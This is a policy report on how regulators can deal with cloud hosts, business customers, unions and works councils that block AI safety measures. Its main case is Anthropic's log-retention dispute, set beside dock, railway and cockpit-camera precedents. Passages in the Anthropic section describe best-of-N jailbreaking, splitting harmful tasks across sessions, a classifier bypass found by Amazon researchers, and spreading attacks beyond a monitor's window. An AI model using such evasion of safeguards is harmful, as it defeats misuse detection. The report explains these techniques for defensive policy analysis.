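# How regulators can reach third parties who are able to block AI safety measures

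## What a practical veto is and why regulators often cannot answer it

AI safety laws place duties on particular companies, mostly those that build AI systems (developers) and those that put them to use (deployers). These companies often need someone else's help to carry out the required steps, such as testing a system, watching for misuse or keeping a human in charge. A developer may run its model on another company's computers, and an employer may need its staff's agreement. When such a third party refuses, the company cannot comply, and the agency that enforces the law frequently has no power over the third party. Regulators of docks and telephone networks faced the same problem decades before AI, and much of the evidence comes from their cases.

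### One log and three refusals

Suppose a warehouse company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to assign shifts and move workers around during the day. EU law treats many systems that manage workers as high-risk. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, which covers deployers, will oblige the company to keep the system's logs for at least six months, so that an inspector can later see what the agent did and when. Three outsiders object. The cloud host, whose computers run the agent, deletes such records by default and will not change its service for one customer. The staff representatives notice that a log of the agent's decisions also records what each worker does throughout the day. The retailer whose orders pass through the warehouse does not want anyone to archive copies of its customer records.

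The warehouse company is the regulated party because the law places the duty on it and the agency can inspect and penalise it. To comply, the company needs the cooperation of the host, the representatives and the retailer. These are third parties, outside the agency's legal reach, which is the set of persons its statute lets it command, inspect or penalise. Each holds a practical veto over a safety measure, meaning that it can stop the measure by not doing its part, even though no statute puts it in charge of AI safety. A safety measure is a technical or organisational step meant to prevent or detect harm from an AI system, in this case the logging. Who counts as a third party depends on the rule. A cloud host may answer to a data protection authority on many other matters and still be a third party for the logging duty.

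The host refuses access, the representatives refuse consent, and the retailer refuses data. The warehouse supervisors would be refusing labour if they declined to read the logs each morning. Refusing consent matters only where another law or agreement requires it. Article 26 only requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system, so where a works council (an elected body of employees) must approve monitoring technology, its veto comes from national labour law. Who can stand in for the refusing party depends largely on what is being refused. Another host may sell the same access, for example, but nobody else can sign for the company's own works council.

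The party that refuses may never have dealt with the regulated party. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the actors around an AI system into seven stages, from chip makers through cloud providers and data suppliers to developers, deployers, platforms and end users. The cloud provider may in turn depend on others. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Wee, 2026, Internet Policy Review) describes a common arrangement in which a separate company owns the data centre and has borrowed to build it. If that company defaults, lenders several contracts away from the warehouse can influence whether the service continues.

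### Where an agency's power ends

An agency has only the powers its statute gives it. In *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC* (1986), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service between US states, wanted state regulators to follow its method for depreciating telephone equipment. Some states refused, and the telephone industry and the government's lawyers argued that such refusals would deprive the national network of investment. The U.S. Supreme Court did not dismiss this concern, but it held that Congress had barred the FCC from regulating service within a state. It said that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it, and that the frustration of a federal policy was no substitute. Although state commissions are public bodies, the same reasoning about the source of an agency's power applies to a private company such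 as a cloud host.

A legislature can even impose a duty on the third party without giving the agency power to enforce it. In April 1973 a federal safety inspector visited the docks at Camden, New Jersey, and saw only about 50 of 225 longshoremen wearing the required hard hats. Their employers had supplied the hats, put up signs and slipped reminders into pay envelopes, but many of the men had tried the hats, found them uncomfortable or cumbersome, and stopped wearing them. The employers said that firing them would bring a wildcat strike. In *Atlantic & Gulf Stevedores, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission* (1976), the Third Circuit assumed that a strike was likely and considered whether the agency could act against the longshoremen themselves. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 does require employees to follow safety standards, but every provision on citations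 and fines concerned employers. The judges concluded, "with considerable misgivings", that nobody could penalise the men under the Act. Congress could have provided for such penalties, as it had in its coal mine safety act of 1969, which allowed penalties against miners as well as mine operators.

Geography also limits regulators' reach. As Curl and Rozenshtein observe, ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction, and many of the actors around an AI system are abroad.

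Private agreement does not solve this problem, at least not directly. The Law Commission's *Privity of Contract* (1991) states the English rule that a contract generally cannot give rights to or impose obligations on anyone who is not a party to it. Parliament relaxed the rule on rights in 1999 but left the rule on obligations in place. American law is the same on obligations. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), the majority thought it "goes without saying" that a contract cannot bind a nonparty. So nothing the warehouse company promises the agency in a settlement will bind the host.

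In *Waffle House*, the same rule helped an agency. A grill operator had agreed with his employer to take any dispute to private arbitration, and the employer argued that this limited what the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency against job discrimination, could seek for him in court. The agency had not signed the agreement, so it kept all its powers. By the same logic, the warehouse company's contract with the host does not reduce the regulator's powers over the company, but the regulator still has no power over the host.

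### What the refused company can do

The company can try to comply another way, for instance by recording on its own machines what it sends to the agent and what comes back. It can withdraw the product. It can carry on and break the rule, which is tempting where penalties are small (the government proposed fines totaling $455 for the Camden employers). Or it can plead that compliance is impossible.

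Whether that plea succeeds depends on how the legislature wrote the duty. Article 26 builds in the excuse by requiring deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the host holds the logs and will not release them, the warehouse company has a decent argument that it has no duty to keep them, and the safety measure fails without anyone breaking the law. A regulator might reply that a company controls whatever it could have bargained for, and that this one chose its host freely. The wording of Article 26 does not settle which of them is right.

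The hard-hat rule had no such wording. The Third Circuit accepted that infeasibility could be a defence but ruled against the employers because they had not shown that they had run out of options. They had not bargained with the union for the right to discipline workers who did not wear hard hats, had disciplined nobody, and had not asked for more time or for a variance, which is permission to protect workers by an equally effective method. In a later hard-hat case, OSHRC, the review commission that hears such disputes, noted that employers in Boston who lost on the same point had never tried discipline either. Wording like Article 26's lets the measure lapse when somebody else refuses to cooperate. The hard-hat wording is harsher because it holds the regulated party responsible for that refusal, but it gives the company a reason to press for cooperation.

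The judges were in effect denying that the longshoremen had a veto. They thought enforcing the rule might lead to a strike, after which the longshoremen might wear the hats. They had some grounds for this, since employers in the port of Norfolk had enforced the same rule successfully, though longshoremen in San Francisco had resisted it. If a host will keep the logs for a higher fee, the company faces only a cost. A refusal is a veto when the company could not get the measure done by paying any reasonable sum or by finding a substitute in the time allowed.

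The law can turn a host's refusal from a veto into an added cost. Under the EU's Data Act, Wee notes, cloud providers must remove obstacles to switching and help their customers move elsewhere, so a customer whose host refuses can leave if it can cover the cost of moving. Moving can be expensive because the customer may need encryption keys, licences, staff and replacement capacity. With a proprietary AI service, the exported data may also not preserve what the model could do. When the British provider UKCloud went into liquidation in 2022, the government provided £20 million of working capital, which helped keep public services running while customers left.

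### How vetoes add up

One veto is often manageable. Several together are much worse than they look, because the chances of agreement multiply. If five parties must all agree, and each does so independently with probability 0.9, the probability that all five agree is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If each party independently agrees 90% of the time, the chance that ten parties all agree is about 35%. For five parties to have a 90% chance of all agreeing, each would have to agree about 98% of the time.

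The 0.9 is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the parties decide independently. If four of the parties follow the fifth, the joint probability is 0.9. If no two parties ever refuse together, their 10% chances of refusal add up and the joint probability drops to 0.5. Asking a second time would raise each party's probability to 0.99, and the joint probability to about 0.95, if everyone who refused had a fresh 0.9 chance of agreeing. They rarely do, because the reason for refusing usually remains, just as a hard hat that a man took off because it was uncomfortable will be as uncomfortable next week.

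Only the probabilities for parties that nobody can replace should be multiplied together. If there are two suitable hosts, each independently willing with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one agrees is 0.99, so hosting is unlikely to block the measure. Finding a substitute for a party can therefore help a regulator as much as persuading that party.

### Refusals that protect people

Some refusals protect legitimate interests. The logging duty in Article 26 gives way where other law, "in particular" the law on personal data, provides otherwise, so the EU's legislators thought that some privacy claims should override the logging duty. Unions of pilots and train drivers have argued along similar lines against cameras in cockpits and locomotive cabs. Businesses also object on grounds of confidentiality, as several large customers did in 2026 after the AI developer Anthropic began to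 keep logs of their use for 30 days. Donald McFarlane, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* (2026), compares a company that holds a client's data to a bailee, someone who looks after another person's goods and may use them only as agreed.

Rule-makers can also learn from a refusal. The longshoremen knew that head injuries were a small fraction of injuries on the docks, perhaps 1%, and thought the hats addressed a danger they hardly faced. The Senate committee behind the 1970 Act had heard that the most successful plant safety programmes were those that employees helped to design.

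But whoever holds a veto usually looks after only its own interests. The retailer in the example will not suffer if the agent overworks people and no log shows it. A host that finds logging a nuisance can make the same privacy argument as a host that cares about its customers' privacy. An agency without legal authority over the hosts cannot demand documents from either, so it will have difficulty telling them apart.

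### Blocking, enforcing and the regulator's replies

Regulators sometimes want private parties to withhold their cooperation. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines liability for people who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to help the wrongdoer, as an accountant can with a fraudulent client. This is the same power as a practical veto, but used to block harm instead of a safeguard. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a newer form in which US agencies make large companies police their business partners. For example, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Google to require privacy protections in its contracts with service providers.

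When an agency enlists an enforcer, it gives that company a duty to act against somebody else's wrongdoing. It only wants a third party that blocks a safety measure to let somebody else comply, or at most to help. The two are easy to confuse because the same large companies appear in both roles. Van Loo's account also suggests why contractual pressure so often fails against a blocking party. His enforcer-firms are usually clients, or at least crucial partners, of the companies they police, and can ruin those companies by taking their business elsewhere. A warehouse company cannot threaten a global cloud host in this way.

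Regulators can respond to a practical veto in four ways. They can require the regulated party to pass its legal duties on to its suppliers through a contract term called a flow-down clause. They can supervise the third party directly, usually after a designation, which is a formal decision that names the party as subject to their authority. They can enforce a duty not to obstruct, which forbids the third party to interfere with another's compliance but requires little or nothing else of it. Or they can invoke an override, a rule that prevails over the private contract, or the collective agreement between an employer and a union, that the third party relies on to refuse.

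## Cloud hosts and large customers

Sometimes those legal tools are unnecessary because the company can change the safety measure until the third party stops objecting. In June 2026, Anthropic began to keep 30 days of records of how customers used its strongest models. Customers with confidential data refused, and in November it released a version that leaves the records with the customer. No law required the records and no AI regulator took part, so the case shows how far a company can get by redesign alone and what it has to give up.

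### Who controls each layer of a deployed model

A commercial AI model runs behind several layers of protection. Security around the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stops people from stealing a copy to run themselves. Real-time filters block dangerous requests and answers. Stored logs let reviewers find misuse that the filters missed. Identity checks control who may use the model, and shutdown controls make it possible to cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether.

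Who controls these layers depends on how the developer distributes the model. A customer can buy access from the developer or through a cloud marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from many developers. Some developers also publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

| Layer | Sold directly | Sold through a cloud marketplace | Downloadable weights |
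|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Host, whose computers hold a copy | Nobody |
| Real-time filters | Developer | Developer designs them, host runs them | Whoever runs the model |
| Stored logs | Developer | Host, unless it passes them to the developer | Whoever runs the model |
| Identity checks | Developer | Host, though the developer may approve customers for restricted models | Whoever runs the model, for its own users |
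| Shutdown | Developer | Host, often at the developer's request | Whoever runs the model, for its own copy |

On a marketplace, the developer relies on the host at every layer. For example, the host's security protects the model's weights. Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, presents that protection as a selling point of Bedrock in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Developers who sell directly also have to secure the buildings that house their machines. Anthropic is building its own data centres, and in October 2026 it added their physical security to the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

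The filters are more of a joint effort. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the ones around Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Smaller AI systems called classifiers read each exchange as it happens and block anything that looks like a potentially harmful cybersecurity task. Anthropic deliberately made them so cautious that they also block many harmless requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic builds the classifiers, but Amazon's researchers found a way to get past them and prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time.

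Identity checks were much weaker. On 12 June the US government, which had learned of Amazon's finding, ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer filters that only approved partners can use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic could switch them off itself on its own service but, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, had to ask AWS to revoke access on Bedrock.

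The host also holds the customer's account. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS sends questions about suspicious use to the email address on that account and may suspend a customer who does not reply. (Laws that would make cloud hosts verify their customers belong with direct supervision, later in the report.)

Nobody can enforce these measures on a model whose weights are public, because whoever runs it can leave out the filters, keep no logs and ignore a request to stop. On Bedrock, AWS stores suspicious traffic for most OpenAI models but not for the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Storing that traffic would achieve little, since someone with bad intentions could run the same model elsewhere.

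### Why Anthropic wanted the logs

Before June 2026, Bedrock customers had an assurance that their prompts and the model's answers stayed inside AWS's systems, and that developers such as Anthropic never saw them. According to InfoQ, this assurance got Bedrock through companies' legal and security reviews. Some customers who bought directly from a developer had zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or answers after processing them. There were exceptions to this, such as images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps because the law requires it to report them.

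Anthropic came to believe that it could not catch the most serious misuse under these terms. Its staff finished an internal report on data retention in March, and by early May the company was working on new practices for "certain future models". Under the resulting policy, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic would require 30 days' storage of all prompts and answers for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, starting on 9 June and covering every platform that offered them. Customers could keep zero retention on older models. By default no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

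The case for storage is that some attacks do not show up in any single request. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. Suppose that each variation has a 1 in 200 chance and that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The 1 in 200 figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows why a filter that is right 99.5% of the time may not be enough. If a system examines each request alone and then deletes it, some 500 unusual requests will appear unrelated. Comparing them would show that one person was trying the same thing all afternoon.

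An attacker can also split a job into requests that each look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Stolen credentials cause a similar problem, because a thief's requests from a real customer's account look ordinary one at a time. In September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from session to session.

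These examples make a good case for keeping logs for a while, but they do not establish that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never argued that it was.

### Why regulated customers refused

The June rule ended the assurance that Bedrock customers had relied on. To use Fable 5, they had to turn on a setting that let AWS pass their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. AWS told them in its launch announcement that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

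Anthropic could not have collected logs from Bedrock without AWS, so AWS could have blocked the measure, as the cloud host does in the warehouse example. Instead, AWS built the setting in time for launch day, and the resistance came from customers.

Few large customers objected to monitoring as such. Large companies have long watched for misconduct by their own staff, and according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, they wanted help doing the same for AI agents. But they objected to a new outside company holding their data and possibly reading it. A firm that adds such a company often has to notify all its clients and amend its contracts with them. Many firms also work under rules about who may see particular material, such as drug-safety reports or non-public financial information. Lawyers have to protect privilege, the rule that keeps lawyer-client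 communications confidential, and showing a document to an outsider can put privilege at risk. These firms already had staff with the training and clearance to read such material, but Anthropic's reviewers were not part of that staff.

Health data raised a more specific obstacle, because US law allows a hospital to share patient records with a contractor only under a contract called a business associate agreement. InfoQ quotes a Bedrock user with health data who had signed one with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would now offer one too. In Europe, Anthropic would become a "sub-processor", another company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf, so customers would have to revise their data-processing agreements and reconsider the legal basis for each use. One German practitioner called the change a deal breaker.

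Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that the change destroyed the point of Bedrock, which was to be a neutral intermediary between companies and AI developers. He also worried that US authorities could demand the stored data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. This last argument seems weaker than the others, because AWS is also an American company and Bedrock's European customers already faced that risk. The change would add a second company that could receive such a demand.

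Some security specialists thought the customers were overreacting. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that logging is a basic part of security, and that people had once been just as upset about storing their files on Google's servers. He said anyone whose data was too sensitive could run a model with downloadable weights. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs, another security firm, expected companies that insisted on zero retention to get stuck with older models. Both men defended the need for logs, but neither explained why the AI developer had to hold them, which was what customers could not accept.

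The government's order of 12 June concerned who could use the models, not the logs. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described retention as its own policy change, one that "carries real costs for us with customers". But other regulators had helped to cause the customers' refusal. Financial supervisors, data protection authorities and the people who wrote health privacy law had told these customers to be careful about outsiders, mostly without thinking of AI misuse.

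This matters for an AI regulator that might one day require such logs. If a bank refuses because its own supervisor's rules forbid the disclosure, pressure on the bank will only force it to choose which regulator to disobey. The AI regulator would probably do better to work out with the bank's supervisor who may hold and read the logs.

### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's redesign

In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that its decision would be unpopular and put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow". Days later, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would not follow. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to them.

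Under OpenAI's system, a customer with zero retention keeps its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content itself while the customer holds the encryption keys. Automated systems examine the content in either case. When they raise an alert, OpenAI receives its category and severity and uses them to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it in its own records, and can share those records with OpenAI if it appeals.

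Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer.

Within two weeks Anthropic had moved to much the same position. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Eight members of a financial-sector security group had spent months working out with Anthropic who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data.

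AWS had meanwhile solved part of the problem by taking over the review itself. When Fable 5.1 arrived at the end of August, AWS told Bedrock customers that it would keep their prompts and answers inside its own boundary for up to 30 days, that its own staff would do any human review, and that Anthropic would receive nothing. This suited customers who already trusted AWS with their data, but people outside the customer's organization could still read flagged material.

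The full redesign, which Anthropic opened as a public beta on 23 November, removes that reader as well. Suppose that a bank uses Fable through Bedrock:

1. The bank's software sends a prompt, and the real-time filters check the exchange as they did before.
2. The system moves the prompt and the answer into a storage account that the bank owns, encrypts them with keys that the bank controls, and promptly deletes the temporary copies. The bank has to keep the records for 30 days.
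3. AWS runs Anthropic's scanning software on the stored records. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, described these to Bloomberg as occasional 15-minute scans, as Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern across several sessions, it opens a "Safety Case". This lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the transcripts concerned, but contains none of their text.
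5. The bank's security team looks up those transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, notes that Anthropic itself receives only monitoring metadata.

AWS runs the safeguards on Bedrock, and Google runs them on the deployments it manages, so the data never leaves the cloud provider's environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic runs them on its own Claude Platform, including the version it sells through AWS. Microsoft's cloud will follow later. In all these arrangements, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. Customers pay their cloud provider for the storage, a cost that Turow expects to be "immaterial", and Anthropic charges nothing extra.

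Customers have to opt in to the new arrangement. For everyone else, the 30-day rule still applies.

### What Anthropic kept and what it gave up

Anthropic kept the ability it had said it needed most, which is comparing one session with another. Its software could use these comparisons to detect a stolen account, an agent that exceeds its instructions, or somebody trying hundreds of variations of a prompt. Help Net Security observed in September that Anthropic had not said how long a period of traffic the software examines at once. An attacker who knew this could spread an attack over a longer period.

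The main loss is that the provider can no longer check an alert by reading the conversation behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that a scan covers 100,000 sessions, ten of which are attacks. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless sessions. Somebody then has to read the transcripts behind about 109 alerts to find the nine real attacks. When attacks are rare, false alarms will often outnumber them. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could read the transcripts. Now the customer's security team has to read them, and Anthropic sees the alerts but not the transcripts, so it largely depends on what the customer reports. Anthropic accepts that human review of flags adds value, both by confirming real misuse and by clearing false positives.

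This division of work makes sense when the customer is the victim. A bank whose credentials have leaked has a strong reason to investigate, and it knows better than Anthropic what its employees normally do. The arrangement is much less reassuring when the customer is the culprit, or when the culprit works in the security team that receives the alert. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the scheme only to eligible organisations, and it still applies its real-time filters and usage policy to all their traffic.

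Anthropic also lost a source of information about new attacks. In June it had justified retention partly by saying that the logs let it "research and mitigate jailbreaks", meaning techniques that get around a model's protections. Its staff cannot open the transcripts, and it has promised not to use the data to train its classifiers. It will learn the details of a new jailbreak only if the customer shares them.

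It is also unclear how well the new design can connect activity at different customers. If an attacker uses stolen accounts at five companies, each company can examine its own transcripts, but nobody can compare all five sets, though Anthropic might notice five similar alerts in the metadata.

Anthropic aims to build, by January 2027, a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. If such a system could work inside a customer's storage, it could make up for some of the loss of human readers.

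Customers have to trust that the provider's software does only what the provider says it does. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk abstract by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues for technical guarantees in place of promises. These include confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a machine that the machine's operator cannot look into, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems.

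The redesign also took time, and Anthropic did not make customers wait for it. From September, eligible customers could use Fable under zero retention for their own internal business applications. On Bedrock this concession lasts until 31 December 2026. The filters still apply, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, but until a customer moves to the new system, nobody can look back across its sessions for the attacks that Anthropic described in June. Anthropic had called retention "essential" in August, but a few weeks later it suspended retention for the customers who had refused, so their refusal did work as a veto for those months.

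### Refusals that the redesign did not end

The announcement of 1 September did not satisfy all large companies. On 14 September The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that some were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of advanced models. NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears* gives the details. The chip maker Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, barred its employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, wanted an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention before it would offer the models to its own customers.

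These companies set the limits because they suspected that AI developers might learn from their intellectual property, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they do not train on business customers' data unless the customer opts in. This is a different concern from a bank's worry about confidentiality rules, and changing where the transcripts are stored only partly addresses it. C Spire, a telecoms company, already had contracts that ruled out training on its data, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, it was still uneasy about the technical usage data that the contracts let the developers collect. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also sends metadata to Anthropic, because otherwise Anthropic would learn nothing about misuse.

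Palantir's demand for an irrevocable guarantee is even harder to meet. A large US utility made the same demand and cancelled its planned test of Fable when Anthropic refused. Anthropic's terms let it modify or withdraw zero retention, including in response to misuse. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to end zero retention for particular customers on written notice, and in cases of severe risk its staff may then read content its classifiers flag. Both companies have a good reason to refuse, because a developer that could never withdraw the privacy it had granted could do little about a customer it came to suspect except cut that customer off.

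Strictly speaking, a customer who refuses to buy a model does not block any safety measure, since there is then no use to monitor. Anthropic could have kept its June rule and lost the business, but it wanted to sell to these companies and OpenAI was offering them an alternative. If a law had required every developer to keep such logs, customers could not have avoided logging by switching to a rival, and Anthropic would have been under less pressure to find a better design. Customers could still have stayed on older models, if the law exempted those, or run open-source models on their own servers, cut off from outside networks, as the aerospace company Northrop Grumman does. The developer would then see nothing. A regulator that insists on the strictest version of a logging rule may therefore end up with less monitoring than one that accepts customer-held logs.

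The redesign worked as well as it did because the banks objected to a part of the measure that wasn't essential. They could accept logs and automated scans, and Anthropic could detect most of what it cared about without holding or reading the logs. The longshoremen at Camden objected to the hard hat itself, so changing who owned the hats would not have helped. Similarly, the staff representatives in the warehouse example will object to the log wherever the company stores it.

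## Unions and works councils

A company that cannot persuade its cloud host can look for another one, but labour law determines which staff representatives it must deal with. Legislators wrote that law to protect pay, jobs and privacy, but it affects AI safety because many safety measures, such as the warehouse log, also record what employees do.

### How labour law gives workers a veto

In most of the American private sector, an employer whose staff have a union must bargain with it before changing their working conditions. Cameras or logs that managers could use for discipline normally count as such a change. If talks in good faith reach an impasse, the employer may go ahead with its last offer. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces these rules, cannot impose contract terms on either side. In February 2026 it also declined to make a hospital that had refused to bargain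 pay its staff for the lost chance to bargain, according to Mondaq's *NLRB Declines To Overrule Ex‑Cell‑O* (2026). The law therefore gives a union time and a bargaining position, but the union gets a firm veto only if the employer signs a contract that rules the measure out, because the employer cannot change that contract before it expires without the union's consent.

Employers often reply that the union has already agreed. Endurance Environmental Solutions, a waste company in Kentucky, decided to put video cameras in its 400 trucks, citing a contract clause that reserved general management decisions to the company. In the NLRB's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (2024), the majority held that a union gives up its right to bargain only where the contract makes this "clear and unmistakable", and that a general clause does not. Under the earlier test, the Board had looked first at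 whether the contract's wording covered the change. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in its briefing *NLRB Returns to Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Test* (2024), expected the new ruling to make it harder for employers to change conditions in the middle of a contract.

The ruling may not last. Board member Marvin Kaplan dissented. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, he noted that the union represented the drivers of only five or six of the 400 trucks, and that the company had apparently never put cameras in those. The NLRB's summary (2024) adds his point that any employer can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, which rejects the stricter test, so the Board would in practice be unable to enforce it. Endurance did appeal there, and Law360's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC v. NLRB* listed briefs from 2025 but no decision by April 2026. The Board could also overrule the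 decision itself. By tradition this takes three votes, and Mondaq's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026) reports that Republican members reached that number in August. In September the Board started to undo other decisions from the Biden years, according to the National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026). If it also returns to the older test, a broad management clause may again be enough for an employer to install cameras without negotiating.

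Airlines and railways come under a separate statute, the Railway Labor Act, which gives unions much more power to delay changes. If a railway wants to change its agreement with a union, the dispute is "major". The railway must then leave working conditions as they are during negotiation and federal mediation, and the mediators decide when mediation has failed, which can take years. If the two sides only disagree about what their existing agreement allows, the dispute is "minor" and goes to arbitration, and the railway can usually act in the meantime. Under a 1989 Supreme Court decision about railway drug tests, a dispute counts as minor if the agreement arguably allows what the employer wants to do.

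That distinction mattered when Kansas City Southern, a freight railway, decided to film its crews. Each locomotive would have one camera behind the engineer, pointing at the controls, and another pointing at both crew members. The company told two unions, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET) and SMART, that this was a management decision and that it would not bargain even over the effects. The same day, it asked a federal court in Louisiana to confirm its position. The unions argued that the cameras were a serious change in working conditions, so the railway first had to go through the Act's full bargaining process. SMART told its members that the company had agreed to keep the cameras off until the court ruled, and warned that they could be disciplined for covering or moving them.

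The unions delayed cameras but did not keep them out of the industry. By 2019 all the largest US freight railways, including Kansas City Southern, were installing them voluntarily, according to *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2019), a proposed rule from the Federal Railroad Administration, the railway safety regulator.

A German works council has more formal power than an American union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's consent to introduce or use technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system that can monitor staff, whatever the employer intends, so it covers most software that records who did what. An employer that goes ahead without consent risks a court order to stop. If the two sides cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation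 committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair who breaks ties. The committee's decision replaces the agreement. A German employer therefore cannot impose its last offer, as an American one can, but the committee can approve a system over the council's objection.

### Cameras in cockpits and locomotives

US airlines and railways come close to an experiment on how far workers' objections can hold up a safety measure. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air and rail crashes but can only recommend rules, has asked for cameras in cockpits since 2000 and for cameras and microphones in locomotives since 2010. The two regulators that could require them, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Railroad Administration, belong to the same government department. Both industries bargain under the Railway Labor Act, and unions in both objected.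 Yet passenger railways must have cameras in the cabs of their lead locomotives by October 2027, while no airline has to have them.

In aviation, the push for cockpit cameras began with a fire on Swissair Flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in September 1998 and killed all 229 people aboard. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2003) supported American calls for the cameras, and Canada's transport ministry promised to require them. By 2005 the ministry was making any rule conditional on international agreement, which was never reached. In the United States, the FAA and the NTSB tested a camera on a small aircraft and used it to read more than 50 of the measurements that a flight data recorder stores, though the test also revealed weaknesses in the technology. By 2014 the NTSB had sent the FAA 14 recommendations on the subject and found the response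 to all but one unacceptable.

When the Canadian board closed its file in March 2026, no major aviation authority required cockpit cameras in airliners. According to that file, the FAA's stated reasons for not requiring them were pilots' privacy, data security and cost. The FAA set up a committee on recording technology in 2023, with the pilots' union ALPA (the Air Line Pilots Association) as one of three co-chairs. In the FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Interim Report* (2025), the committee wanted the agency to address privacy and misuse before requiring any cockpit camera. It was more open to cameras in new turbine helicopters, whose manufacturers would have two years to fit them.

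Two rail crashes strengthened the case for cameras in train cabs. In September 2008, a commuter train engineer in Chatsworth, California, was texting when he passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. In May 2015, an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after taking a curve at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight. The cab had no camera, and investigators took a year to conclude that radio traffic about another train had probably distracted the engineer.

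In 2014 the FRA had asked an advisory committee of railways, unions and others to consider cameras, but the committee never reached a consensus. The agency said in the month of the Philadelphia crash that it would propose a rule anyway, covering both freight and passenger trains. That December Congress passed a statute that required cameras only in passenger trains and gave the FRA two years to write the rule. The agency proposed a rule that excluded freight trains in July 2019 and finished it in October 2023, almost six years late.

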